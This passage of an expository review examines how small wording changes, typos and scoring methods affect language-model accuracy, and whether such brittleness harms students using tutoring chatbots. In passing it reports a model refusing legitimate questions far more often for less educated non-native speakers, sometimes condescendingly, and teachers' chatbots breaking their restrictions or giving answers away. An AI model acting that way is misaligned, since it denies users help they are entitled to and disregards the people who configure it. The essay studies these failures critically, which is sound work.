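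- **Too little computation.** The same model may fail a problem when it must answer at once and solve it when it can write out its reasoning.
- **Interference.** A small network can contain a general method for a type of sum while memorised answers still get in its way.

Interference could explain the surgeon riddle if the model is able to reason through it but gives the memorised answer before doing so. But such explanations need evidence, or they could be used to excuse any failure. Grzankowski and colleagues, for instance, attribute models' trouble counting the r's in "strawberry" to tokens, which hide the individual letters. Yet when McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that were each a single token, both got over 99% right. The models had access to the letters in some form, so tokens can't be the whole explanation.

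The other major objection is that wording sways people too. Survey researchers have known for decades that equivalent questions can get different answers. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, although they know it was Noah. Nobody concludes that they can't understand the question. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues found that people, like models, can do a task well despite irrelevant instructions, so a model's success with such instructions isn't evidence of an inhuman process.

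Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, asked both people and five open models to rate how offensive texts were and to name the emotion in them, using ten versions of the instructions for each task. They measured how far each version shifted the distribution of answers from that of the original, with 0 meaning no difference. The average shift was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models.

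People were probably not more brittle than the models, however. Only ten people answered each version of a text's instructions, compared with 100 answers from each model, and small samples differ by chance. Comparing the effects of each change is more informative. The figures for people hardly varied from one version to another (a standard deviation of 0.03), while those for models varied a lot (0.14). Replacing the names of the emotions with near-synonyms shifted people's answers by 0.44 and the models' by 0.35 to 0.48. Typos and reversed label order affected people less than models.

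This only partly supports the objection. People and models both responded to new labels, which arguably change the question. But changes that carry no meaning affected models more than people, and the argument relies on those changes.

The argument also depends on what "understand" means. A strict definition requires the same response to every equivalent wording, which most people would also fail to give, while a loose one requires only a single sensible reply. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that tests alone can settle where to draw the line. The argument seems strongest when it concerns one specific ability, the failures recur across many wordings, and researchers have tested the other explanations.

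Without such tests, it is unclear why the 2023 tutor failed. ChatGPT said it would wait for the student, then carried on. It may have learned only that "I'll wait" is a suitable reply to such an instruction, or it may have understood the instruction but produced the more likely text anyway. One way to find out would be to show the model transcripts of lessons, with the instruction worded in many different ways, and ask whether the tutor had obeyed it. If the model reliably spotted the lapse in others' lessons but kept repeating it in its own, its problem would be following the instruction rather than understanding it.

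## How large the effects are in recent models

Many of the largest effects described so far come from models that are small or at least two years old. The broadest test of newer models is Brittlebench, which Romanou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, revised in October 2026. They made fifteen kinds of small change to the questions in existing tests and compared each model's scores on the changed and original questions.

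### Fifteen changes to six tests

The main results come from six multiple-choice tests: MMLU (school and university subjects), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions), MathQA (word problems), GPQA (graduate-level science) and LogiQA (logic). Eight models took them. Two are commercial, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and six are open models from the Llama and Qwen families. The changes fall into four groups:

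- Word-level changes: typos, deleted function words such as "of", words split in two or run together, spaces around punctuation, and random runs of up to ten spaces.
- Padding: five quotation marks, five spaces or five newlines at each end of the text.
- Augmentation: a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing: GPT-4o rewrote the question with different words, with a different sentence structure, or freely.

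Some of these changes are heavy. The typo program gives each word a 50% chance of being altered, so about half the words in a question have typos.

The researchers checked whether altered questions kept their crucial information, and 99.8% did, but the check covered only typos and deleted, merged and split words. The judging model found five failures among 2,400 questions. For example, splitting "greater than" could break a question's logic, and deleting "of" could make a quantity ambiguous. The judges saw each original beside its altered version, which may have made the altered one seem clearer than it would alone. Three people rated the paraphrases separately, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

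### What the changes cost

The table gives each model's loss in percentage points, averaged over the six tests, with no worked examples in the prompt. Each figure is the loss from the *worst* change in its group:

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
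| Qwen 3 8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Taking the worst change makes the losses look larger than a typical change would cause, especially in the word-level group, which has six members to the others' three. The average word-level change cost Claude Opus 4.5 about 3.2 points and GPT-5 about 5.5. The separate figures are more useful (a minus sign means that the score rose):

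| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4.28 | 9.32 | 9.32 |
| Deleted function words | 4.56 | 8.34 | 6.15 |
| Runs of spaces | 6.49 | 4.50 | 9.42 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.19 | 3.68 | 1.10 |
| Split words | 1.90 | 3.55 | 6.28 |
| Quotation marks at the ends | 1.87 | 0.77 | 21.61 |
| Spaces at the ends | −1.46 | −0.83 | 3.56 |
| Newlines at the ends | −1.00 | 0.11 | 3.29 |
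| Persona | 0.96 | 4.01 | 14.78 |

Ten newlines made almost no difference to GPT-5's score, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored slightly better with them. This is somewhat reassuring about the stray newline of 2023, but only for choosing correct answers. The paper's headline figure of about 21% comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 21.61 points to padding with quotation marks, not newlines.

GPT-5's score fell by between 3.5 and 5.7 points with ten of the twelve changes that weren't padding, whether the change was a persona, a split word or a careful paraphrase. Such a uniform loss may have a cause other than the wording, such as answers in a form the scoring software couldn't read. If so, typos lowered its score by about five points beyond that loss, close to the drop for Claude Opus 4.5.

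The comparison between the two commercial models is uncertain. Romanou and colleagues repeatedly resampled the six tests to see how much the results depended on the choice of tests. The 95% interval for the worst word-level loss was 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5.

With only one run per version of a question, the figures also include some run-to-run variation. The scores depend only on the chosen letter, so they don't reflect a worse explanation or a switch from one wrong answer to another. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning to save computing power, and it would probably have scored higher with more reasoning. Both commercial models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

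### Rankings and combined changes

A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This counts any change of order, however small, and some of the models had similar scores to begin with. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the order stays the same, better shows how much the ranking changed. Swapping two neighbours in a list of six lowers it to 0.94. The average was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, little more than the effect of one such swap, but 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for newlines. So newlines reshuffled the open models considerably, even though they hardly affected the commercial ones.

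In a case study, the researchers applied pairs of changes to the MMLU questions given to Qwen 3 8B. Some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either change alone, and the result depended on which change came first. The case study covered only one small model and one test, so it doesn't show that a commercial chatbot would lose as much accuracy from combined changes.

The largest losses came in HumanEval, a test of writing Python functions. Word-level changes cut Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8% and Qwen 3 32B's from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models copied broken words such as "numbe r" from the prompt into their programs, which then failed to run. But splitting a name in code isn't harmless, and the check that changes preserved meaning didn't cover HumanEval.

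### Whether reasoning helps

A model that reasons step by step may be able to work out what a garbled word meant before it answers. Romanou and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 and three word-level changes: typos, deleted function words and extra spaces. Reasoning improved accuracy overall, correcting 3,413 of 83,870 answers while making 1,454 correct ones wrong. But it did little for robustness, since the changes lowered accuracy by 2.38 points with reasoning and 2.79 without it. A second model judged the reasoning to be slightly worse when the question contained these changes.

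Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found that reasoning could even make things worse. They altered one letter in 10% of the words, either by substituting a neighbouring key or by swapping two adjacent letters. These are average scores over four tests covering reading, common sense and school mathematics:

| Model | No typos | Wrong key | Swapped letters |
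|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points from wrong-key typos when it reasoned and 9.3 when it didn't. It answered only 100 questions per test, so some of the difference between those losses could be chance. The smaller loss is still more than twice that of Claude Opus 4.5 when half the words had typos, which suggests that the choice of test and model matters at least as much as the number of typos.

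Some of the alterations may also have changed what the questions mean. Zhu and colleagues report that failures in mathematics mainly involve numbers, and swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, which makes it a different problem. Zhao and colleagues did not alter digits in their typo tests for this reason.

According to the paper, reasoning fails to repair typos because a typo produces unusual tokens that also draw a disproportionate share of the model's attention. The researchers repaired the tokens and the attention in four small models, separately and together. When they restored the normal pattern of attention but left the broken tokens, three of the models did significantly worse, presumably because their attention was now on the right positions but the tokens there were still wrong. Restoring the tokens alone reliably helped one model. Restoring both recovered between 45% and 71% of the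 lost accuracy in three of the four. Step-by-step reasoning, spell-checking and asking a model to repair the text did not consistently restore the scores.

Tests of newer models are harder to compare with these. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turned 620 science problems into conversations of 3 to 13 turns and introduced faults along the way. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Most of the faults change the content, for example by adding a false premise or leaving out a condition, but a few resemble meaning-preserving changes, such as swapping in equivalent scientific terms. Some models that were more accurate on the intact problems declined more than weaker models did. An error could also have no visible effect for several turns and then make a later step wrong. A single-question test would miss this delayed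 effect, which is relevant to uses with many turns, such as tutoring.

### How much of it is the scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that researchers have blamed models for faults in the scoring. They point to two common scoring methods. Rigid matching looks for the answer in a fixed form. If the expected answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", a score based on shared words gives it half marks. The second method ignores the written reply and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. This can go wrong if the prompt asks for a reply that starts "I have chosen option". The natural first token is then "I", so the probabilities of the letters A to D at that point may reveal little about the model's choice.

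One study ran seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six tests. It kept the questions the same but used twelve versions of the instructions, which varied the wording, the option labels and the requested form of the answer. The study scored the replies in the usual way, then again by having a language model judge whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer.

The scoring method made a large difference for some models. With probability scoring, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the twelve versions. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with 0.5 points with the judging model. The judging model also made the ranking of the four open models more stable. The average rank correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on the harder GPQA.

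The result doesn't seem to depend on recent progress in the models. Using the judge instead of matching cut the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 for Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model from the family behind the 76-point spread in the older formatting studies. Matching isn't always the problem, since the two methods gave almost the same results on a mathematics test where the matching program could recognise equivalent expressions.

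Three students checked the judge by marking 3,600 answers by hand, and they mostly agreed with it. By their marking, only 73% of the questions got the same verdict, right or wrong, with all twelve versions of the instructions. On GPQA the figure was 52%. This is a strict measure, since one odd verdict in twelve counts against a question, but it means that whether the model was right depended on the wording for about a quarter of the questions. These changes don't show up in an average because gains and losses cancel out, as they did in Salinas and Morstatter's tests of single spaces. A steady average is useful for comparing models, but a student who asks a question in only one wording may still get a wrong answer that another wording would have avoided.

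How far does the objection reach Brittlebench? Romanou and colleagues did not score by token probability. Their models wrote out an answer and had to put the chosen letter inside a special tag, and a program read only what was in the tag. A model that chose the right option but forgot the tag would therefore get no credit. There are several signs that this happened:

- Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.9% with quotation marks around the prompt, and only 10.7% when the prompt also had worked examples. Guessing would normally give 20–25%, so many of its answers were probably unreadable.
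- On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Llama 3.3 70B scored 53.8% with no changes at all. Zhu and colleagues got 69.8% from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on the same test.
- The experiment on reasoning excluded answers that the program couldn't read. There, three word-level changes cost Claude Opus 4.5 an average of 2.8 points without reasoning. In the main results, the same three cost it 5.1. The two averages weight the tests differently, which may explain part of the gap.

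The objection is therefore strongest against the small models' huge losses from padding, Llama 3.1 8B's loss from a persona, and the ranking changes caused by padding. It may also explain GPT-5's uniform losses. It is weaker against the losses from typos and deleted words, because Hua and colleagues tested neither and the 2.8-point loss remained when unreadable answers were not a factor. The two papers mostly agree on paraphrases, since seven of the eight models in Brittlebench lost little or nothing from them on average.

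### Size, tuning and examples

If some models really are less sensitive than others, it would help to know why. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models. They looked inside the calculation instead of only at the answers. An interaction is the effect that words have together beyond their separate effects. In "He is a green hand", for example, the last two words together suggest a beginner, which neither does alone. For two words $a$ and $b$, the interaction is

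$$I = v(a,b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\varnothing)$$

where $v$ is the model's score for the correct answer when it can see only the words in brackets, and $\varnothing$ means neither. If the score is 3 with both words, 0.5 with either one and 0 with neither, the interaction is 2.

The researchers then changed small details around the question, such as "Answers" to "ANSWERS", and measured how much the important interactions shifted. They divided each shift by the average size of the interaction before and after. If an interaction falls from 2 to 1, the result is 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67. If it changes sign, the result is 2, the maximum. The averages ran from 1.27 for the most stable model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3, so even the best model's interactions shifted a great deal. Four factors went with lower sensitivity:

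1. Instruction tuning. Almost every instruction-tuned model was less sensitive than its base model.
2. Size. Within a family, larger models were less sensitive.
3. A dense design, in which every part of the model works on every token. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts, were more sensitive even when a similar number of parameters was active. A small change in the prompt may send the text to different parts.
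4. Worked examples in the prompt. The first example made the most difference.

All four factors mainly stabilised interactions between a few words, which were already the most stable, and had little effect on interactions between many words. Further experiments with paraphrases, reordered instructions and open-ended questions gave the same four factors.

These scores don't correspond directly to wrong answers. In the researchers' example cases, between 60% and 80% of the important interactions were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same. Models with lower scores tended to give more consistent answers, but other studies that count answers have less clear results on what helps.

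A larger model from the same family is probably a somewhat safer choice, but size clearly doesn't remove the problem. In Brittlebench, the largest loss from word-level changes fell from 9.3 points to 8.5 and then 7.5 as Qwen models grew from 4 to 32 billion parameters, but padding hurt the middle-sized model most. Zhu and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter model still lost 13 points in school mathematics to swapped letters, though it held steady on yes/no questions. *LANTERN* (2026), which tested small open models on several question sets, found no clear correlation between size and robustness.

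Worked examples are even less dependable. When Romanou and colleagues added them to the prompt, the loss caused by newlines in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 3.3 points to 20.3, and the loss caused by typos in Qwen 3 32B rose from 7.5 points to 18.3. The examples may have made the required form of answer less clear, since the Llama model's score on unaltered questions also fell, from 43.5% to 33.1%. A worked example could therefore make a model's interpretation of the task more stable but still worsen its results if it shows a different form of answer from the one the instructions require.

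### Training on many phrasings

Developers can also train a model to ignore differences in wording. The obvious way is to show it each training question in several phrasings. In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (University of Potsdam), Sadrieh (2026) examined the model's internals during such training and found that the phrasings interfere with each other.

Training adjusts each of a model's parameters up or down to make the right answer more likely. Sadrieh calculated these adjustments separately for each phrasing of a question. In a small Llama model, at least two phrasings produced opposite adjustments for 57% of the parameters. Ordinary training averages the adjustments, which cancels about a fifth of their total size.

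The thesis proposes two ways to avoid this. In the first, Prompt-TIES, the software works through three steps for each batch of questions:

1. For each phrasing, it discards the smallest 20% of the adjustments.
2. For each parameter, it adds up the remaining adjustments to see whether the total is positive or negative.
3. It averages only the adjustments that have the same sign as the total.

Suppose three phrasings produce adjustments of +3, +2 and −4 to one parameter. Their average is about +0.33. Because their sum, +1, is positive, Prompt-TIES drops the −4 and averages the other two to get +2.5. The other method, Prompt-DARE, discards 20% of the adjustments at random in the first step and enlarges the rest to compensate.

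Sadrieh trained four models on 48 sets of questions and tested them on 11 others, with phrasings they hadn't seen. Sadrieh measured how much the score for each question varied between phrasings, excluding questions the model never got right. Both methods roughly halved this variance in the two smallest models, which have 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. Simply shuffling all the phrasings into the training data gave the highest average score in three of the four models, but it didn't make answers to individual questions more consistent.

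The thesis also helps explain why nobody has found the ideal wording. On average, 54% of the variation for a single question came from the pairing of question and phrasing. A phrasing that helped with one question hurt with another. Choosing the best phrasing overall would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

The new methods somewhat reduced accuracy in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, although the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model did better with them than with any other method. The software also has to store a separate set of adjustments for each phrasing, so a question with ten phrasings needs ten times as much memory for adjustments as a question with one. The methods' advantage disappeared in the two 8-billion-parameter models. Sadrieh had trained those with LoRA, a less resource-intensive technique that adjusts a small set of added parameters, and suspects that adjustments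 of this kind don't combine well. It is unknown whether the methods would work on a large model with full training.

A model that answers consistently can still be wrong. Sadrieh examined six questions on which the ordinary model's answers had varied most. After training with Prompt-TIES, the model's answers to four of them no longer changed with the phrasing, but one of those four answers was wrong.

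The scoring objection may apply here too, because the main measure was how closely the words of an answer overlapped with those of the reference answer. Sadrieh chose this measure because, he argued, comparing the probabilities of the possible answers can hide sensitivity. The right option may remain slightly more probable than the others while the text the model writes changes a great deal. Hua and colleagues found that probability scoring exaggerated sensitivity, but they varied the labels and the requested answer format, which makes the letter probabilities unreliable. They and Sadrieh can both be right about their own tests. The thesis did not test typos, so a model trained this way might handle a reworded question better and still do badly on a misspelt one.

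## Why brittleness matters in classrooms

A lower benchmark score on misspelt questions doesn't prove that chatbots harm anyone's education. The argument that brittleness matters in classrooms has four premises:

1. Students' messages are short and error-prone, and some groups of students make more errors than others.
2. Chatbots respond differently to such messages.
3. The difference affects what students learn.
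4. Teachers are unlikely to notice the problem or prevent it.

If all four premises are true, some students get worse teaching because of how they write, and nobody corrects the problem. There is good evidence that students write very short messages, that some groups make more spelling errors, and that teachers' own tests leave many faults in place. The second premise has good support for older and smaller models but less for the newest ones. The third has the least support, because no study seems to have measured how a small change in a prompt affects what a student learns.

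### How students write to chatbots

The median message in *EduWild* was nine words long, and other studies also show that students put little into their messages. In *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor*, Groher, Heissenberger and Vierhauser (2026) gave a Python tutor to 39 business students, two thirds of whom had never programmed. The researchers logged 354 interactions but merged them into 304, because students sometimes split a question across messages. Of the 304, 31 were pieces of code with no question and 17 were brief follow-ups such as "Yes please".

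Younger students write even less. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, report a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools of Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education nonprofit Khan Academy that coaches students without giving them the answer. They sorted the messages that 563 students sent it during mathematics exercises:

| What the student sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to the tutor's question | 39.4% |
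| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A low-effort message, such as "idk" | 12.6% |
| Something off-task, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

Short messages don't necessarily contain many errors, though. Students can't make a typing mistake when they click, and they have few chances to make one when they type "48". Neither study counted misspellings. The Khanmigo paper includes paraphrased messages that keep the students' style, including "couldnt" and "bigger then 90", but these examples are too few to show an error rate.

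Even a fairly careful writer will often send a misspelling. If a student misspells one word in twenty, a nine-word message has a 37% chance of containing at least one misspelling (1 − 0.95⁹). For a student who misspells one word in five, the chance is 87%. After three such messages, the chance is 75% for the first student and nearly 100% for the second. The error rates are invented, but they illustrate how quickly misspellings build up over a conversation, and all of them stay in the prompt.

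Children, dyslexic students and people learning English make more errors than other writers. The teachers in *Who's the Best Detective?* did not count a child's misspelt answer as incoherent, because such errors are common at that age. *A Computer-Based Method to Improve the Spelling of Children with Dyslexia* (2015) analysed thousands of errors by dyslexic children in English and Spanish, including split words ("mis understanding"), joined words ("alot") and wrong endings ("warnment"). People with dyslexia tend not to notice errors as they read, so rereading a message before sending it may not help them much. About a tenth of the students in the Khanmigo trial were dyslexic.

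Many devices correct spelling as people type, so it is unclear how many of these errors reach a chatbot. A device may also replace a misspelled word with one the student did not mean.

### Whether some students get worse replies

*Native Design Bias* (2024) comes closest to testing the second premise with real messages. It used more than 12,000 prompts from a diverse group and found that models were less accurate when the writer was not a native English speaker. Most of the writers rated their own English at one of the two highest levels on the European scale, so the study provides little evidence about beginners, for whom the gap could be larger. The models' replies also changed substantially when the prompt mentioned, or the model inferred, whether the writer was a native speaker.

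A better-known study, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), tested only the effect of such information. It put a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question and left the question unchanged. On a test of common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B all did worse when the biography described a non-native speaker or someone with little education. On science exam questions, GPT-4's losses were too small to rule out chance. Claude Opus also refused to answer almost 11% of the questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The researchers read Claude's refusals to less educated users and judged about 44% of them to be condescending or mocking.

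These results are disturbing, but none of the questions contained a spelling mistake. The study tested how three models from 2024 reacted to a description of the user. Language models wrote many of these descriptions, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues admit that they may exaggerate stereotypes. The finding is relevant to a tutoring chatbot that stores a profile of each student, or to a student who begins with "sorry my english is bad". Nobody seems to have directly replicated the study with newer models.

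More recently, Zhou and colleagues simulated requests from second-language writers. Each step up in an aspect of fluency went with only slightly better replies, but the weakest and strongest writers are three steps apart, so the gap between them could reach about 0.4 points on a five-point quality scale. That is twice the gain from a tenfold increase in model size. The gap mostly persisted when the researchers compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, although better grammar then went with slightly worse replies.

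The models rarely copied misspellings, but prompts with poor organisation or a narrow vocabulary tended to get replies with the same faults. This matters to students who want help with an essay because their own English is weak. However, all the requests were for writing tasks.

Not every difference is unfair. A tutor should use simpler words with a beginner, and some of what Zhou and colleagues counted as lost vocabulary may have been sensible simplification, though that wouldn't excuse wrong answers or refusals. A stronger reason to doubt that brittleness matters in classrooms is that the newest models cope well with ordinary misspellings. Claude Opus 4.5 lost only about four points on multiple-choice tests when half the words contained typos, and most students would make far fewer. Some systems also ignore spelling by design. The developers of the automated marker in *Measuring What Matters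 -- or What's Convenient?* didn't want spelling to affect its scores, so that students could concentrate on the content.

The premise is therefore plausible for second-language writers, but the size of the effect in current chatbots is unknown. There is hardly any evidence either way for dyslexic students, because nobody seems to have tested current chatbots with their messages.

### Effects on learning

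A worse reply does harm only if the student relies on it, and students often don't. In the Khanmigo trial, the median student messaged the tutor in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Suppose misspellings made five more replies in every hundred wrong, and this student relied on one reply in each session where they messaged the tutor. The extra errors would then affect fewer than 1% of the sessions in which the student made a mistake (0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085).

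The trial's results suggest the same. Students with access to Khan Academy and Khanmigo gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year more in mathematics than students in the usual remedial lessons, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Oreopoulos and Low note that Khan Academy's exercises achieve about as much without an AI tutor. If the tutor's replies added little, small differences between them can't have mattered much. The researchers also found no sign that the effect varied with students' characteristics, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out moderate differences.

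Learning can depend on how a tutor behaves. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) had 400 adults practise writing equations for problems about fences. After each attempt, participants got one of four kinds of feedback: the correct answer, a standard explanation, the same explanation with comments on their own error, or a chat in which a model asked guiding questions. The chat participants corrected 64% of their errors during the conversation. On similar questions later, they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people who had read either kind of explanation. The personalised explanations were no better than the standard ones, and neither was clearly better than the correct answer alone.

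This suggests that brittleness in how a chatbot conducts a lesson may do more harm than brittleness in what it says. Participants benefited from having to respond, and a tutor that answers its own questions, as ChatGPT did in 2023, removes that need. A slightly clumsier explanation might make no difference. The experiment was short and its participants were adults, so it is only loosely comparable to a school lesson.

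Oreopoulos and Low describe an experiment in which Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students either an unrestricted GPT-4 chatbot or one restricted to tutoring-style guidance. Students with the unrestricted chatbot solved more practice problems but did worse in a later exam without it, while those with the tutoring version avoided this harm. If a small change to the prompt made the tutoring version start handing out answers, that version could plausibly become like the unrestricted one. But that would require a large and lasting change in behaviour, and no one has shown that a typo or a newline causes one in a current model.

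Wrong content could also do damage because students often miss it. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, studied people learning science and technology online with a chatbot that made factual errors. Most struggled to detect the errors, even with access to reading materials and the internet. According to Li's university (Stevens News), non-native English speakers and people with less experience of chatbots were less likely to report them. If non-native speakers also receive more wrong answers, as the second premise suggests, the two disadvantages would add up.

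*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) raises a similar concern about a model's feedback on a mock statistics exam that 70 students took. The model made errors even though the instructors had given it the correct answers. The paper warns that some of these errors could give students misconceptions without their noticing, a "silent" effect on learning. This is reasonable to expect, but the study did not measure what the students learned from the feedback.

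### Repairing a misunderstanding

A student who gets a strange reply can write again. If this usually works, a misreading delays the student by a few seconds, and the third premise is much weaker.

In *When LLM Tutoring Responses Work*, Abrar, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026) analysed 16,851 chatbot replies to 203 students in a university course on artificial intelligence, using a language model to label what each student did next. The share of next messages showing that the problem was still unresolved ranged from 1.4%, after the chatbot had checked a student's work, to 11.6%, after it had diagnosed a bug. Encouragingly, most conversations seem to have moved on without much trouble.

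However, these figures leave out two kinds of failure. The last reply in each conversation has no next message, so students who gave up don't count. These 2,214 last replies make up roughly 13% of the total. A student who believes a wrong answer and moves on would also look like a success. The students were also fairly advanced, so they probably found it easier than most to say what had gone wrong. In Liu and colleagues' data, 28% of conversations by students and other intended users ended after a single exchange, without any repair, although some of those people had probably got what they wanted.

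*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites evidence that models commit to an early misreading and struggle to recover, though they can often correct an error once someone tells them where it is. If the biology tutor takes "miosis" for meiosis when the student meant mitosis, a student who already knows that mitosis produces two identical cells will see the mistake and can reply "no, mitosis", but one who is meeting both words for the first time may not notice it.

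Chatbots also rarely ask what the student meant. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites a study of conversation logs in which humans were 15 times more likely than models to ask follow-up questions. The problem is worse when students split a request over several messages, as some of the Python students did. Models do about 30% worse this way than when they get the whole request at once. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) notes that the 30% comes from simulated users who never correct the model, so real students may fare better. It also found that rewriting the user's input to clarify the intention recovered much of the loss.

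Correcting a poor reply also takes effort. Zhou and colleagues argue that a weaker first reply is unfair even if the student eventually gets a good one, because less fluent writers need more time and more messages to get it. A student who finds writing hard may be misunderstood again in each extra message.

So the reply somewhat weakens the third premise, but mainly for misunderstandings that the student can see, and very little for errors that look like good teaching.

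### What teachers notice

The best evidence on the fourth premise comes from *EduWild*, which Liu and colleagues published in October 2026. They collected 1,726 conversations with 217 chatbots that educators had built during a professional development course. They had the teacher's instructions for each chatbot, so they could compare what it did with what the teacher had asked for. Of the conversations, 900 came from the intended users of 35 chatbots, and 741 came from teachers trying out their own.

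The chatbot skipped a required step in 53.8% of the 900 conversations and gave incorrect content in 10.1%. In 37.1% it overloaded the user with too much information or several questions at once, in 33.4% it never explained what it could do, and in 16.6% it did something the teacher had forbidden. The rates differed greatly between chatbots. For example, the answer was given away too early in 8.6% of conversations overall, but one physics tutor did this in about 54% of its 113 conversations.

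*EduWild* shows that teachers' chatbots often fail to follow instructions, but not whether students' typing mistakes make this more likely, because Liu and colleagues did not vary the prompts. Comparing failures in transcripts with and without misspellings could offer a first check, though students who misspell more may differ in other ways. Everyone in the dataset was an adult in or around higher education, so the failure rates may not apply to schools.

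The teachers' own test chats had a median length of 1.3 minutes, compared with 3.2 minutes for the intended users, mostly because the teachers replied faster. They took 33 seconds over each reply instead of 59, and both groups exchanged a median of seven messages. The testing was therefore less careless than the short chats suggest. The teachers also uploaded 201 files, typically course materials or samples of student work. Many of the 217 chatbots were course exercises that no student ever used, so the teachers had little reason to test them thoroughly.

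Still, a few quick chats can easily miss an infrequent failure. The 741 test chats covered 177 chatbots, or about four each. If a small change in wording caused a failure in 5% of conversations, four tests would miss it about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). A failure that occurs in 53.8% of conversations would show up at least once in four tests about 95% of the time. Teachers presumably saw many of these skipped steps and either didn't recognise them, didn't mind or couldn't fix them. These estimates are rough because teachers may have changed the instructions after testing, and 40% of their chats with the released chatbots took place after the first student had arrived.

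Testers who know the subject and write fluent English also can't easily produce the messages a confused student would send, let alone a dyslexic one, and running more test chats wouldn't solve this. Teachers may still miss failures when they read the replies. *Ceci n'est pas une explication* (Knight, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI feedback in language learning can fail in ways that are difficult for both teachers and learners to detect.

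Teachers can find such problems if they look for them systematically. Lecturers at the University of Wollongong tested SmartTest, a chatbot for law students, in five rounds and recorded every conversation. In the first three rounds, between 40% and 54% of conversations contained at least some inaccurate or misleading feedback. The lecturers then switched from long problem scenarios to short-answer questions, and the figure fell to between 6% and 27%. Finding and reducing the errors took a research project, and a teacher with five classes is unlikely to read every transcript.

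### A wrapper that reduced the failures

Prevention may be easier if the platform does the work. Liu and colleagues built a wrapper, a layer of extra instructions around the teacher's chatbot that leaves the teacher's own prompt unchanged. It has three parts:

1. Before any student arrives, the model reads the teacher's prompt and lists what the student is supposed to do. It must support each item with an exact quotation, and the software checks that the quotation really appears in the prompt.
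2. The chatbot opens the conversation by explaining its role and asking any first question that the teacher requires.
3. For every reply, the model receives the teacher's prompt, the list and the conversation so far, together with six instructions aimed at the six most common failures. One tells it to ask for only one piece of information or one small action at a time.

To test the wrapper, the researchers recruited 200 college students in the United States and assigned them at random to the original or the wrapped version of ten popular chatbots. Each student read a description of the course, played the part of someone taking it and chatted for at least three minutes. The language model that had labelled most of the earlier conversations then looked for failures:

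| Failure | Original chatbot | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped a required step | 43.9% | 32.2% |
| Gave too much information at once | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| Asked several questions at once | 27.7% | 1.1% |
| Broke one of the teacher's restrictions | 12.1% | 5.0% |
| Gave incorrect content | 10.3% | 2.1% |
| Did not explain its role | 6.9% | 0.9% |
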